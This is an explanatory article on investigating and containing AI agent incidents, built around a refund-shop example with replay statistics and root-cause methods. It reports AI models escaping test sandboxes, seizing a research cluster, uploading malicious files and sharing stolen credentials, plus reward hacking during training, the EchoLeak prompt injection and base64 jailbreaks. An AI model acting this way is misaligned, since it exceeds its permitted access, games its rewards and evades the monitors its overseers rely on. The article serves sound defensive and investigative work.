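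A 30-day default works for failures that somebody notices quickly, but not for misses, which trigger no extension. A letter to Anthropic from the Office of Representative Casar, a member of the US Congress, describes how the company's models gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests. The earliest incident took place in April 2026, and Anthropic learned of it only after it began reviewing old transcripts on 23 July. If Anthropic had deleted those transcripts after 30 days, the review could not have found the April incident. But these were test records, which raise far fewer privacy concerns than customers' conversations.

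The refund shop could compromise by keeping full conversations for 30 days and a stripped record for a year. The stripped record would hold versions, tool calls, amounts and guardrail scores, with no names or message text. When someone opens an incident, the shop would lock the full record of the sessions involved. Six months later, an analyst could still find every order with two $375 refunds and work out when the pattern began, but could no longer check whether a customer had planted a command. That loss seems acceptable for a shop, though perhaps not for a bank.

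### Choosing what to stop

Published advice conflicts on what to do first. The trade site DZone recommends freezing evidence in the first hour and starting containment in the second. Microsoft tells responders to stop ongoing harm first and investigate in parallel. Microsoft's order is better when an agent is paying out money every few minutes. DZone's order is meant to prevent an engineer from quietly fixing the system and overwriting its state in the process. Responders can usually address both concerns by starting with a step that stops the harm without changing anything an investigator needs.

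The smallest such step is to *block one feature*. The shop's chat page could stop taking refund requests and send those customers to an employee, while the rest of the service continues. Because this disrupts little, staff can do it before they have strong evidence. Microsoft also mentions content filters and throttling, which slow a failure down while the team finds out how far it extends. But blocking a feature works only if the team has identified every affected part of the system. If the shop also has an email agent that reads the same help page, that agent will keep overpaying.

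*Withdrawing the refund tool* would stop both agents from issuing refunds. The shop can make its permission check deny every refund, or cancel the credentials the agents use, and neither measure depends on a model following an instruction. The agents can still talk to customers and pass them to a person. The shop also has to check whether another tool has the same effect, because an agent that can't pay a refund might issue a $750 gift voucher instead.

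*Rolling back* the model or its prompt suits a failure that began after a change, and it restores the full service. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a rollback during training. In February, the company saw signs that a model called Mythos Preview was learning to earn rewards without doing the assigned tasks. It discarded three days of training and resumed from a copy saved before the behaviour appeared. A rollback would not help the shop, because the fault lies in the help page and an older model would read the same page. Rolling back also restores the older version's faults, and it overwrites the current configuration unless someone saves it first.

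*Stopping the whole system* is right when nobody knows how far the failure extends, or when the agent is acting on other people's systems. Because this affects every user, *AI incident response plans*, from the privacy association IAPP, recommends that companies use temporary alternatives where they have them. A shutdown can also be slow. On 19 July 2026, a security alert at OpenAI went off at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the test runs at 17:37. In between, the agents gained administrator control of a research cluster. By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down all work involving the family of models responsible, but on 29 July they found another saved version of it still in light use. OpenAI is now building tools to find and halt tests by workload, agent type or task. A smaller company can get much of the benefit from an up-to-date list of where each of its agents runs.

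### Stopping without losing the evidence

Restarting a machine erases its working memory, and rebuilding it can erase the disk too. A safer order is to cut the agent's network access and credentials, pause the machine, copy its memory and disk, and only then shut it down. If a chatbot runs on a supplier's model, the company can export the sessions, system prompt and settings before anyone edits them, though it can't copy the model itself.

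OpenAI's responders followed this principle at several points. When they found on 5 July that agents had taken over an internal software-package service, they took the service offline but kept its storage. On 20 July, they saved the files that the agents had left in an outside account and arranged to remove the public copies. The saved files included Hugging Face credentials. When OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, the company confirmed it had already replaced two of them during its own investigation, which helped establish that both companies were studying the same incident. OpenAI later moved the saved versions of the model into restricted storage instead of deleting them, so that the model could still be tested.

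Responders also tend to save what fits their first guess. An employee who suspects a planted command may save the customer's message but overlook the help page. *The first 72 hours after a frontier AI incident*, a proposal on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts evidence first, before a preferred explanation can become the official account. A fixed checklist, such as the fields in the refund record, helps because it doesn't change with what the responder believes.

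### When the guardrail itself breaks

Guardrails crash and time out like other software. When they do, the system either blocks whatever they can't check (*fails closed*) or lets it through (*fails open*).

Suppose the guardrail in the earlier example, with 10 million requests a day and one violation in 10,000, stops working for an hour. About 417,000 requests arrive, including 42 violations, of which the guardrail would have caught 40. If the system fails open, those 40 get through. If it fails closed, it refuses nearly 417,000 harmless requests. Failing closed therefore makes sense only if one violation does more harm than roughly 10,000 refusals. Instructions for making a weapon plainly do that much harm, but rude messages to a shop's chatbot do far less.

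A company can make this comparison separately for each kind of action. In the refund shop, payments and deletions of records should fail closed, because a customer can wait an hour for a refund but the shop may never recover the money. Answers about opening hours can fail open. The shop should save whatever passes unchecked and run the repaired guardrail over it afterwards to find violations that got through.

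The arithmetic is valid only if people behave as usual during the outage. An attacker who discovers that very long messages crash the guardrail can use them to disable it if the system fails open, or to shut down the service if it fails closed. Either way, the outage needs a separate alarm. The company also has to choose in advance whether the system fails open or closed. Otherwise, the system will do whatever a programmer happened to write for when the guardrail doesn't return an answer.

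### Who may stop and who may restart

IAPP lists who can make the "no-go" decision among the questions to settle before an incident. Microsoft recommends a single incident commander, who needs clear authority but doesn't have to be the best engineer.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, outlines the company's AI Safety Incident Response Plan. OpenAI may learn of a possible incident from automated monitoring, employees, users, regulators or the press. Staff decide whether it qualifies, set its severity and notify the right teams. Response teams then contain it and determine its root cause, scope and impact. Afterward, the company works on longer-term fixes. OpenAI does not specify in the outline who can halt a system or approve its restart.

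On 27 June, OpenAI's responders traced suspicious network activity to agents in a cybersecurity test, and the on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop. In August, after the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI announced a rule that puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue. The most severe alerts from its chain-of-thought monitoring now page responders at any hour, and those responders may end the experiment themselves. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

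An agent can still do a lot in 30 minutes. On 11 July, OpenAI's agents uploaded a malicious file to Hugging Face at 04:35 UTC, and by 05:04 they had shared working credentials for its production systems with one another. Fortune also reported that the alert may take up to 30 minutes to reach staff, so an hour could pass before anyone has to pause anything. OpenAI is working on software that ends a test if nobody answers the page, and eventually wants fully automatic shutdown for severe cases. It estimates that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. A warning that early would matter far more than a faster pause, but the estimate is probably generous because OpenAI made it after improving its monitoring with knowledge of what the agents did.

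The rule also relies on people to recognise false alarms correctly under time pressure. Anthropic found that its reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed training tasks as false positives, which left those tasks in use for longer. A responder who wants to keep an expensive run going could easily make the same mistake. Requiring a written reason before anyone closes a severe alert would at least leave a record that others could check.

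Restarting a system deserves a stricter rule than stopping it, because a mistaken restart can repeat the harm, while a mistaken stop usually wastes some hours of work. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, two days after it discovered the compromised package service, and on 8 July agents reached the internet again by another route. The company now says it will define who can approve a restart, and it is bringing models back one workload at a time with extra restrictions. The refund shop could let any support employee withdraw the refund tool. Restoring it would require approval from the incident's owner and a second person with no sales target, after a test in which the system refuses the second of two $375 refunds.

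### Anthropic's halts and restarts

Anthropic halted several kinds of work after it disclosed on 30 July 2026 that its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems in three incidents. The models were taking part in cybersecurity tests in an outside company's environment, where someone had left internet access open by mistake. Anthropic's 31 August post gives the status of the halted work on that day but no exact restart dates.

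| Activity | Length of the halt | Position on 31 August |
|---|---|---|
| Outside partners' cybersecurity tests of unreleased models | Not stated | Under way again, with new practices for partners |
| Anthropic's own cybersecurity tests of those models | Brief | Under way again, with new monitoring and stronger isolation |
| Higher-risk training environments for unreleased models | Several weeks | Mostly under way again; some high-risk environments still waiting for manual review or an updated classifier |

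The main new safeguard is a classifier that checks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. It blocks the action before execution, ends the task and alerts a person, so containment no longer depends on someone responding to an alert. Anthropic had to modify the classifier for use in training, because a model that loses rewards whenever a monitor catches it may learn to avoid the monitor.

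Anthropic restarted most of this work before it had finished investigating. On 31 August, its analysis was still in progress and an independent review by METR was only planned. Restarting early is defensible if the new barriers hold whatever the cause turns out to be. Anthropic cites a search of recent internal test transcripts, which found no escapes from its own sandbox to forbidden outside systems. The search did find configuration errors that models had used, and the company was still correcting them. All of this is Anthropic's own account, and the search could find only the kinds of escape that its monitors recognise.

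### Guardrails that block the investigators

Hugging Face, the target of the July breach, had a different problem when its staff investigated. They wanted AI models to reconstruct the sequence of events from a log of more than 17,000 attacker actions. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that they first tried leading commercial models, but the suppliers' guardrails blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands and the guardrails could not distinguish a responder from an attacker.

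The company switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one anyone can download and run), and ran it on its own machines, so the credentials in the log never left the company. It estimates that the analysis took hours, while the usual methods would have taken days. Hugging Face advises others to vet a capable model for this purpose before they need it, and adds that it isn't arguing against safety measures on commercial models.

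A company that investigates its own guardrails should expect the same obstacle, since its evidence is mostly text that guardrails are meant to block. It can test for this in advance by giving its chosen analysis model a sample of old blocked requests. That model should have no tools except read access to the log, because the log may contain a planted command that has already worked on another model.

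## Establishing the chain of causes

With the evidence saved and refunds suspended, the shop can find out why its agent paid $750 on one order. The investigator starts with a timeline. It has to begin well before the conversation, because most of the conditions behind the payments already existed when the customer wrote in. (The dates and times here are invented.)

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 3 February | An employee publishes the help page, which promises a full refund for broken goods |
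| 12 May | An engineer writes the refund policy, with a limit of $500 per call |
| 1 June | The shop puts the agent into service and lets it search the help pages |
| 8 June, 14:01:40 | A customer reports a broken $750 coffee machine |
| 14:02:03 | The agent retrieves the help page |
| 14:02:11 | The agent requests $750, and the permission check denies it |
| 14:02:19 | The agent requests $375, and the payment goes through |
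| 14:02:26 | The agent requests another $375, and the payment goes through |
| 10 June | An employee reads the session and finds the two payments |

In *When Errors Become Narratives*, a study of failures in one AI assistant, Wu (2026) recommends that every incident report also state how long the failure went unnoticed and who noticed it. In this case, the failure went unnoticed for two days, until an employee happened to read the session.

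The investigator then states which limit the system crossed, and when. The shop's limit applies to the order's total, so the violation came at 14:02:26, when the second payment brought that total to $750. The guardrail had fired at 14:02:11, but that was not the violation because no money moved then. The investigator therefore has to explain why nothing stopped the second payment, as well as why the agent asked for so much.

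The limit failed even if the shop owed the customer the full $750. The essay *hazardous states and accidents* gives the example of aviation safety boards, which report on a safe landing with less than 30 minutes of fuel left.

### Causes at each layer

At each layer of the system, the investigator asks what made the failure possible and what hid it. The table continues the example, with some invented details.

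| Layer | What made the failure possible | What hid it |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The model may have learned to finish a task by another route after a refusal | The shop had tested single refunds of $450 and $750, never two on one order |
| Prompt | Version 14 gives no refund limit and no instruction for a denial | Ordinary small refunds worked without either |
| Retrieved data | The help page promises a full refund and gives no limit | Until June only people read the page, and employees knew the rule |
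| Tools and permissions | The refund tool accepts several refunds on one order | Each payment looks like a normal partial refund |
| Guardrail | The policy compares each call with $500 and ignores the order's total | It denied the $750, so it appeared to work |
| Monitoring | Nothing adds up refunds by order | The log lists both payments as successes |
| Organisation | Nobody has the job of comparing the policy with the shop's rule | The manager's weekly report counts only denials |

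The shop can't inspect its supplier's training, so the training entry is a suspicion and the investigator should label it as one. Sidhu and colleagues describe a classification scheme that marks each technical cause as "known" or "potential".

Ezell and colleagues sort a longer list of candidate causes into three groups. *System factors* stay the same from one use to the next. They include the training data and feedback, the learning method, the system prompt and the scaffolding, which is the code that passes text between the model, the user and the tools. *Contextual factors* are specific to one use, such as conflicting instructions, a faulty tool or false information. *Cognitive errors* are observable flaws in how the agent noticed something, understood it, made a decision or carried it out. The term doesn't imply a human-like mind. System and contextual factors give rise to these errors,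 which immediately precede the incident.

Ezell and colleagues apply the list to EchoLeak, a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers reported in 2025. An email with hidden instructions could make the assistant disclose confidential data without any action by the user. The scaffolding neither filtered the email nor stopped the disclosure, and the context included an inbox where an attacker could place text. The cognitive error is less clear. Copilot may have mistaken the hidden commands for the user's own request, or it may have identified them as malicious and complied anyway. The public record doesn't show which, and the answer affects the repair. Marking which text comes from outsiders would help if Copilot mistook the commands for the user's, but probably not if it knew they were malicious.

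Incidents that look unrelated can also share a cognitive error. Some models comply with a forbidden request when the user writes it in base64, a code that turns text into a string of letters, digits and symbols. Some succeed at a task in English but fail at it in other languages. In both cases, the model handles the same content differently when its form changes.

In the refund case, the help page is a contextual factor and the split payment is a cognitive error. The list has no entries for the company's monitoring or organisation, so an investigator who relied on it alone would miss the causes in the last two rows of the table.

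### Explanations that prevent nothing

The agent followed the help page accurately, so a busy team that ended its review with "the model hallucinated" would be wrong. That phrase also renames the event without explaining it, and would fit almost any wrong output. The only change it suggests to the shop is replacing the model, but a new model would read the same page.

Even when a model invents something, the most useful cause to fix may be elsewhere. In one of Wu's cases, a malformed character in scraped text caused a request to fail, and a logging function wrote the error messages into the data for the next model. That model had instructions to look for themes, and it wrote a confident analysis of a fictional "Hugging Face platform crisis", unrelated to the July breach. The assistant sent the analysis to its user. The most important repair was a small change to one line of code that sent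 log messages to a separate channel. Wu documents four cases of invented content and concludes that in all of them the model did what its training had prepared it to do with the text it received.

"The prompt was unclear" is a better answer because it points to something the shop can change. Ezell and colleagues also count an underspecified prompt as a possible factor. If the shop added a line forbidding refunds of $500 or more without approval, overpayments would probably become rarer. But the tool would still pay whenever a new model or a planted command led the agent to ignore that line. The explanation is also too easy to reach, because after any failure someone can think of a sentence that would have forbidden it.

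### Five whys, fault trees and CAST

Toyota made the *five whys* well known. The investigator asks why the event happened, then asks why about the answer, and repeats this about five times:

1. Why did the shop pay $750 without approval? The agent made two refunds of $375.
2. Why did it make two? The permission check had denied a single refund of $750.
3. Why did it want to refund $750? The help page promised a full refund.
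4. Why did the page give no limit? Its author wrote it for customers, before the shop had an agent.
5. Why did nobody revise it? Nobody has the job of checking what the agent reads.

The last answer is useful, and a team can reach it in half an hour. But the method follows only one chain of causes, and this one leads away from the guardrail. If the investigator had asked at the second step why the check permitted the two payments, the answers would have led to the per-call limit instead. Two competent teams could identify different causes without realizing it.

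A *fault tree* records multiple causes and how they combine. The analyst starts from the unwanted event and works down through its conditions, joining them with AND if the event needs all of them and with OR if any one is enough. An overpayment happens only if the agent tries to pay $500 or more without approval AND splits the amount after a denial AND no check applies to the order's total. The agent might try to pay too much because of the help page OR a planted command OR a persuasive customer.

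The tree also accepts numbers. Suppose that in every 1,000 complaints about expensive goods the agent seeks too large a refund 40 times, 30 of them because of the help page. Suppose also that it splits the amount after 30% of denials and that nothing checks the total:

> 40 × 0.3 × 1 = 12 overpayments per 1,000 complaints

Correcting the help page still leaves the other 10 attempts, which lead to 3 overpayments. A reliable limit on the order's total prevents all the overpayments because it removes a condition necessary for every one of them.

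Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argues in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026) that fault trees and similar tools were designed on the outdated assumption that accidents come from components that fail. She says software usually contributes to a loss by doing exactly what its developers intended in a situation where that is unsafe. The shop's permission check fits this description because it worked as written. An analyst can still add "checks each call separately" to a fault tree, but has to think of it first, and the method gives little help with that.

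Leveson's alternative for investigating accidents is CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory). It treats a system as safe while controls keep it within certain constraints, and the investigator asks why the people and software in charge failed to enforce one. Here the constraint is the limit on each order's total. The manager sets the rule, and the engineer turns it into a policy. The permission check applies the policy to the agent, which operates the refund tool. Information about the results should travel back up the same chain.

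For each of these controllers, the investigator asks what it was responsible for, what it did and why that made sense given its *process model*, its picture of the system's current state. The permission check had no record of earlier refunds, so it treated the second $375 like the first. The agent had a page that promised a full refund and a denial that didn't mention an employee who could approve one. The engineer had adapted a sample policy and assumed one refund per order. The manager saw a steady count of denials and concluded that the rule was working. CAST thus shows that nobody who could have corrected the policy ever received the total refunded on an order, a finding the other two analyses missed.

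Leveson divides an accident into its events, the conditions that directly produced them, and the systemic causes behind both. At the Texas City refinery, where an explosion killed 15 people in 2005, the direct conditions included broken alarms and trailers parked too close to a hazardous unit. The systemic causes included a failure to act on audits that had identified serious risks. Systemic causes have the widest effect because the same neglect can produce many different accidents.

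CAST is slower than the alternatives because someone has to interview people at every level. Leveson, who invented it, writes that scientific comparisons of her tools with older ones are only beginning. For a limited, recoverable failure, the five whys are probably enough if the team repeats them along a second line of questioning. A fault tree is most useful when a team has data and must choose between repairs. CAST seems worth the extra time for severe incidents and for failures where every component worked as designed.

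### Twenty-two silent failures in one system

Wu's study is one of the few that apply a fixed review procedure to an AI agent over time. The system is Wu's own personal assistant, which runs about 40 scheduled jobs and sends the results to its owner's messaging apps. Between April and June 2026, Wu documented 22 failures that had gone on while every automated indicator showed that all was well. Before any repair, the protocol requires five steps:

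1. Draw the full causal chain, from the starting event to what the user saw.
2. Name the trigger, the amplifier and the concealer.
3. Reconstruct the timeline, to the minute where the logs allow.
4. Explain why the failure happened now, by finding which harmless conditions coincided for the first time.
5. Turn the lesson into a rule or an automated check.

Wu uses *trigger* to mean the event that sets off a failure, not a guardrail firing. The *amplifier* is the design flaw that lets the failure spread, and the *concealer* is whatever keeps people from noticing it. In the refund shop, the trigger was the complaint about the coffee machine, the amplifier was the per-call limit, and the concealer was a log that listed two ordinary successes.

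The division helps in choosing what to repair. There will always be another malformed character or odd complaint, but the amplifiers and concealers are limited in number and belong to the system's owner. According to Wu, every failure that came back had been repaired only by fixing the event that set it off. For example, someone added a missing line of code in one place, and two days later an automated tool left out the same line in eight others.

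The failures stayed hidden for between 13 hours and 60 days. A person reading the assistant's output discovered about 70% of them, although the system had 4,286 automated tests. In the longest case, backups to an external disk kept failing, and Wu tested and rejected six explanations over several weeks. The operating system was blocking both the backup job and the diagnostic tools, which returned empty results that the analysis recorded as normal. An investigator needs to know whether a result is empty because nothing was there or because the tool had no permission to look.

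Wu also reviewed the first 15 failures to see whether the system's daily audit could have caught them. The audit could not have fully prevented any of them. It missed 12 because nobody had thought to check those aspects of the system. The checks Wu added afterwards would wholly or largely prevent 13 of the 15 from recurring.

These figures describe one system on one computer, and Wu doesn't claim that the frequencies apply elsewhere. A failure that a test or audit had prevented would never have entered the study, so a prevention rate near zero was almost guaranteed. The same selection inflates the 70%, which is well above the figure for Microsoft's AI services, where people reported 38.3% of incidents. Failures that nobody has noticed yet are missing. Wu classified the cases with the help of Anthropic's model Claude, which had also helped to build the system, write the reviews and draft the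 paper, and no independent reader checked the classifications. The division into three kinds of cause is most likely to be useful to others, because it doesn't depend on the frequencies.

### Whether there is a root cause

Richard Cook, a physician who studied accidents in medicine, rejected the idea of a root cause. He argues in *How Complex Systems Fail* that such systems have many layers of defence, so a serious accident needs several small faults at once, each necessary but sufficient only in combination. In his view, people who call one of these faults the root cause are satisfying a social need to blame something specific. Kitchen Soap's *each necessary but only jointly sufficient* (2012) applies this to websites, and adds that engineers oversimplify partly because failure makes them uncomfortable and they want the investigation to end.

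In one of Wu's cases, the assistant saved notes in a file whose name the software reserved for another purpose. If that file contained any text, the software instructed the model to reply with a fixed code word when nothing needed attention, and another component removed the code word from outgoing messages. For 13 hours, the user received an empty reply to every message. Each part had worked as designed, so calling any one of them the root cause would be arbitrary.

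Cook also argues that repairs aimed at the last step before an accident achieve little. In his view, an identical accident was already unlikely because the hidden faults keep changing, and each repair makes the system more complicated. Repairs can complicate AI agents too. A tool that Wu built to keep the assistant's settings consistent caused three incidents of its own. But identical failures may be more likely with agents than in a hospital, which rarely meets the same combination of faults twice. A company may run thousands of copies of an agent that all read the same help page, so repairing one exact failure can prevent many repeats.

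MIT OpenCourseWare's teaching notes, *Analyzing Accidents and Incidents with CAST*, warn of "root cause seduction", in which identifying a single cause gives an organisation an illusion of control while it fixes one symptom after another.

Defenders of root-cause analysis can accept most of this. If every cause was necessary, removing any one of them would have prevented the event, so an investigator doesn't have to find a unique cause but does need a rule for when to stop. Ezell and colleagues use a similar test when a factor fits two of their categories, filing it under whichever one best helps to identify a repair.

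The shop could keep asking why until it finds a cause that it can change, and where the change would have stopped the overpayment whatever made the agent ask for it. The per-call limit meets this test, but the help page doesn't, because a planted command could have had the same effect. It is still worth asking why the limit applied per call, because an engineer who copied a sample policy for refunds may have copied the same flaw into the limit on gift vouchers. The shop can't change the supplier's reasons for writing the sample that way, so the inquiry can end there.

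Under such a rule, investigators may stop at whatever is easiest for them to change. Engineers can rewrite a policy in an afternoon, but they can't move a launch date that a manager has set. Nearly every report would then omit pressure to launch, unless somebody with authority over the date takes part in the review. With that safeguard, the defenders have the stronger argument. Cook's objection is decisive against a search for a single cause, but it doesn't rule out an inquiry that names several causes and gives its reason for stopping.

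Language models complicate both positions. If the agent splits a refund after only three in ten denials, a cause may raise the chance of a failure without being strictly necessary for it, and measuring the increase requires repeated runs.

### Reviews without blame

The engineer who copied the sample policy may be the only person who knows where the per-call limit came from. If that engineer could lose their job over the review, the shop may never find out. Google's *Postmortem Culture* therefore asks reviewers to identify the contributing causes without accusing any person or team, and to start by assuming that everyone involved meant well and acted sensibly on the information they had. Google reports that this has made its systems more reliable, but the evidence is only modest because the company is judging its own practice.

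Another reason for restraint, according to Cook, is that people who know how an event ended overestimate how obvious the warning signs were. Once the shop knows about the two payments, the gap in the policy looks obvious, but in May it was one line in a working sample.

A review that blames nobody may also leave nobody responsible. Leveson lists the diffusion of responsibility and authority among the causes of the Texas City explosion, and a review that records only "the policy lacked a limit on totals" could also diffuse responsibility. The Friday Deploy's *Is your "blameless" culture really blameless?* argues that teams must still discuss mistakes openly and then look for the underlying reasons. The review can describe each decision by role ("the engineer adapted a sample policy") and give every corrective action a named owner. It should also record who decided to launch the agent without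 a test of repeated refunds, even if that person is senior. Deliberate concealment calls for a separate disciplinary process because reviewers can no longer assume good intentions.

A team that has learned not to blame colleagues may be tempted to blame the model instead, because that damages no colleague's reputation. But recording "the model hallucinated" as the cause ends the inquiry as early as "human error" did in older accident reports.

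### Whether a language model can find the cause

*CloudIR-Bench* (Tran, Ha and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can name the cause of a failure from a description of its symptoms. It uses 950 public incident reports from Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud, Google Workspace, Atlassian and GitHub, with the sentences that gave away the cause or the repair removed. Eight models received each incident's title and a short summary and had to propose the cause and the repair.

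Automatic scores, which compare the wording of an answer with the published cause, turned out to be misleading. In one incident, customers couldn't attach files to support requests because of a configuration change in a load balancer, the component that distributes traffic between machines. A model blamed a fault in "the backend service, API, or database" and still scored well, because it had repeated the symptom in the right words. So the researchers also read 375 proposed causes from three of the models:

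| Judgement | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and precise | 7 | 2% |
| Correct but lacking detail | 90 | 24% |
| Correct overall, with factual errors | 2 | 1% |
| Wrong, with invented facts | 84 | 22% |
| Wrong through faulty reasoning | 73 | 19% |
| No cause proposed, for lack of evidence | 16 | 4% |
| Wrong for other or unknown reasons | 103 | 27% |

Only 26.4% of the models' answers were correct. Tran and colleagues attribute most of the errors to invention and bad reasoning, but they couldn't explain the largest group of wrong answers. The models almost never declined to answer, even though a short summary often can't reveal the cause.

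The result is weak evidence of what a current model could do with a full record. The three models were GPT-4.1, Qwen3-32B and a small version of DeepSeek-R1, all well behind today's best. They saw no logs and couldn't run any checks. Engineers might also have done badly with the same summaries, but the researchers didn't test this. The published causes also include only what each company chose to disclose.

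Wu's experience comes closer to a real investigation, because Claude worked with the code and the logs. Wu reports that an AI collaborator, if allowed, will quickly match symptoms to plausible repairs. One problem went through five repairs, each leading to another, when the right solution was to copy a single file. This is largely why the protocol requires a complete causal chain before anyone changes the code. A model can assemble a timeline from thousands of log entries, as Hugging Face found, and it can suggest causes that a tired investigator would overlook. Each suggestion should come with the log entries that support it and an observation that would prove it wrong.

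## Testing a suspected cause in a language model

The help page and the per-call limit explain the $750 refund well, but so far the shop has only read its log. An engineer can test the explanation by *replaying* the conversation, or running the recorded input through the system again, with a simulated refund tool so that no money moves.

An engineer learns almost nothing from a single rerun in which the agent behaves well. The invented figures in the fault tree gave 12 overpayments per 1,000 complaints about expensive goods. At that rate, a single rerun would show no overpayment 98.8% of the time even if nobody had changed anything. If the agent does overpay again, the engineer learns that the failure can recur, but not how often or why.

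### How many replays are enough

Suppose a failure has probability p on each run and the runs are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in n runs is then (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the number of runs needed for a 95% chance of at least one failure:

> n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

The approximation holds because ln 0.05 is close to −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p. The shop would need about 250 replays to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one overpayment. For a failure with a rate of 1 in 10,000, the same chance would take about 30,000 replays, which would cost $1,500 at an assumed five cents each.

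If n replays produce no failures, the engineer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. After 500 replays without a failure, the rate could still be as high as 0.6%, which would be 60,000 failures a day in a service that handles 10 million similar requests a day.

Starting the replay partway through the session can reduce the number of runs needed. In the fault tree, the agent splits the refund after 30% of denials, so about ten replays that start from the denial should include at least one split. These replays measure only how the agent responds to a denial, not how often it asks for too much.

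Five hundred replays of the coffee-machine complaint give the failure rate only for that complaint. To estimate the rate across all customers, the engineer should replay many different conversations, since a few unusual ones may cause most of the failures.

### Finding the change that mattered

Suppose that later in the year the shop's agent starts giving customers other people's delivery addresses. The shop has changed four components in the past week. It has adopted a new model version and a new prompt. It has rebuilt the retrieval index, the searchable store of documents the agent consults, and the index now includes old support emails. It has also raised its output classifier's threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 to reduce false blocks.

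The engineer replays 500 recorded conversations through the current system and through last week's, and counts a failure whenever somebody else's address reaches the customer. The current system fails 15 times and last week's fails twice. (These counts and the ones below are invented.)

If both systems were equally likely to fail, each of the 17 failures would have been equally likely to fall in either set, like a coin toss. Seventeen tosses split 15 to 2, or more unevenly, only about 0.2% of the time, so chance is a poor explanation. The failure rate rose by 2.6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1 to 4.5 points. With only 100 replays of each system, the same rates would have produced about three failures in one set and none in the other. Three tosses all land the same way a quarter of the time, so the engineer could not have concluded anything from that result.

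The next step is to restore last week's components one at a time and keep everything else current.

| System replayed | Failures in 500 |
|---|---|
| Current system | 15 |
| Current system with the old model | 14 |
| Current system with the old prompt | 16 |
| Current system with the old retrieval index | 3 |
| Current system with the old guardrail threshold | 13 |
| Last week's system | 2 |

Only the retrieval index stands out. A count near 15 typically varies by about four from chance alone, so the other three swaps show no detectable effect. A gap as large as 15 against 3 would arise by chance about 0.7% of the time. Each of the engineer's four comparisons could have produced a fluke, so the cutoff should be stricter, at 5% divided by four, or 1.25%, and the result still falls below it.

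The engineer now knows which change mattered but not which part of it. The support emails are the obvious suspect, so the engineer could remove only those from the new index and run another 500 replays.

### Two changes that fail only together

Suppose instead that restoring the old index alone reduces the failures to 2, and so does restoring the old threshold alone. Each change then appears to account for all 13 extra failures, which would make 26 in total. But if we start from last week's system and add either new component alone, the failures don't increase, so neither change seems to account for any of them.

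A *factorial test* resolves the puzzle by running every combination:

| | Old threshold | New threshold |
|---|---|---|
| **Old index** | 2 | 2 |
| **New index** | 2 | 15 |

The new index gives the agent addresses. The old threshold blocked replies that contained them, but the new one allows those replies. Statisticians call this an *interaction* because the effect of one change depends on the other. Here the interaction is 13 failures, almost three times its standard error of about 4.6. Testing all four components this way would take 16 combinations and 8,000 replays, so it makes sense to start with the two that the swaps identified.

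The same problem can arise within one session if two of the agent's steps cause a failure only together. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) divides responsibility among the steps using the *Shapley value*, which averages a step's effect over every order in which the steps could be added. In an artificial three-step test where the failure required both of the first two steps, the method gave those steps values of 0.44 and 0.45, and the third roughly zero. For the address leak, it would assign half the responsibility to each change. The factorial table is more useful to the shop because it shows that restoring either component would stop the leak.

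### Reading a transcript and rerunning it

Most published explanations of agent failures come from a person or language model reading the finished transcript. Shah cites a benchmark in which the best model judges identified the responsible step only about 14% of the time. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that a reader can't distinguish a cause of the failure from something that merely accompanies it.

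In one collection of agent-safety tests, the harmful text reached the agent through a response from an outside service in 84.9% of the successful attacks that could be classified. But 84.6% of the tasks delivered the attack by that route, so the figure is not evidence that the route is a weak point. Similarly, if the shop's agent reads the help page in 85% of all sessions, finding the page in 85% of overpayments would be no evidence that the page caused them.

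Pakhomov and Nijkamp propose restoring the session to a point before the decision, changing only the suspected text and letting the agent continue. The shop could compare replays with the original help page to replays with a version that states the $500 limit. A third set, with harmless filler of the same length, would show whether the agent is reacting to the page's content or just to a long document in its context.

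An investigator can also keep the words the same and change where they appear to come from. In one experiment that Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite, researchers took false claims from a model's own reasoning and presented them as coming from a user, a tool or a memory. The rate at which models openly corrected the claims rose by 23 to 93 percentage points. A similar swap might show whether an assistant obeys a planted command because it mistakes the command for the user's request, a question the public record on EchoLeak left open.

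To find the decisive step, Shah keeps the session fixed up to a given step, then repeatedly has the model choose that step again and continue from there. Rerunning an early step also reruns everything after it, so an irrelevant early step can seem to matter. Shah therefore picks the latest step at which a new choice still changes the outcome.

Suppose that in the refund case the agent overpays in 30 of 100 runs restarted just after the denial, but makes the second $375 payment in all 100 runs restarted just after the first. The decisive step would then be the agent's response to the denial, even though the violation occurred at the second payment. Shah validated the method only on small artificial examples with known answers, so its accuracy on real agents is uncertain.

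### Whether the replay matches the original

A replay can mislead if the restored system differs from the one that failed. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested this in a simulated environment where tools sometimes fail at random, using a fixed script in place of a language model. They took snapshots at 24 points and restored copies from each. Copies from the same snapshot always agreed with one another, but they diverged from the original run at 9 points when tools failed 5% of the time, and at 20 points when tools failed 20% of the time. The snapshots had omitted the program's position in its sequence of random numbers. When the researchers saved that too, the copies matched the original run at all 24 points.

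Agreement among replays is therefore not enough, and an investigator should also compare an unedited replay with the original. How much a mismatch matters depends on what the investigator wants to know. The task's final result never differed in these tests, so a shop that only wanted to know whether $750 had left its account might not have been misled.

Language models have another source of variation. Identical requests often get different answers even at temperature zero, when the model always picks the most likely *token* (a word or part of one). Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains that computers round numbers, so adding them in a different order can change the sum. Servers process requests in batches, and the batch size, which depends on how busy the server is, affects the order of the additions. According to *The Hidden Math Bug That Makes AI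 Unpredictable*, the lab sent 1,000 identical requests to a large open-weight model and received 80 different answers, all with the same first 102 tokens.

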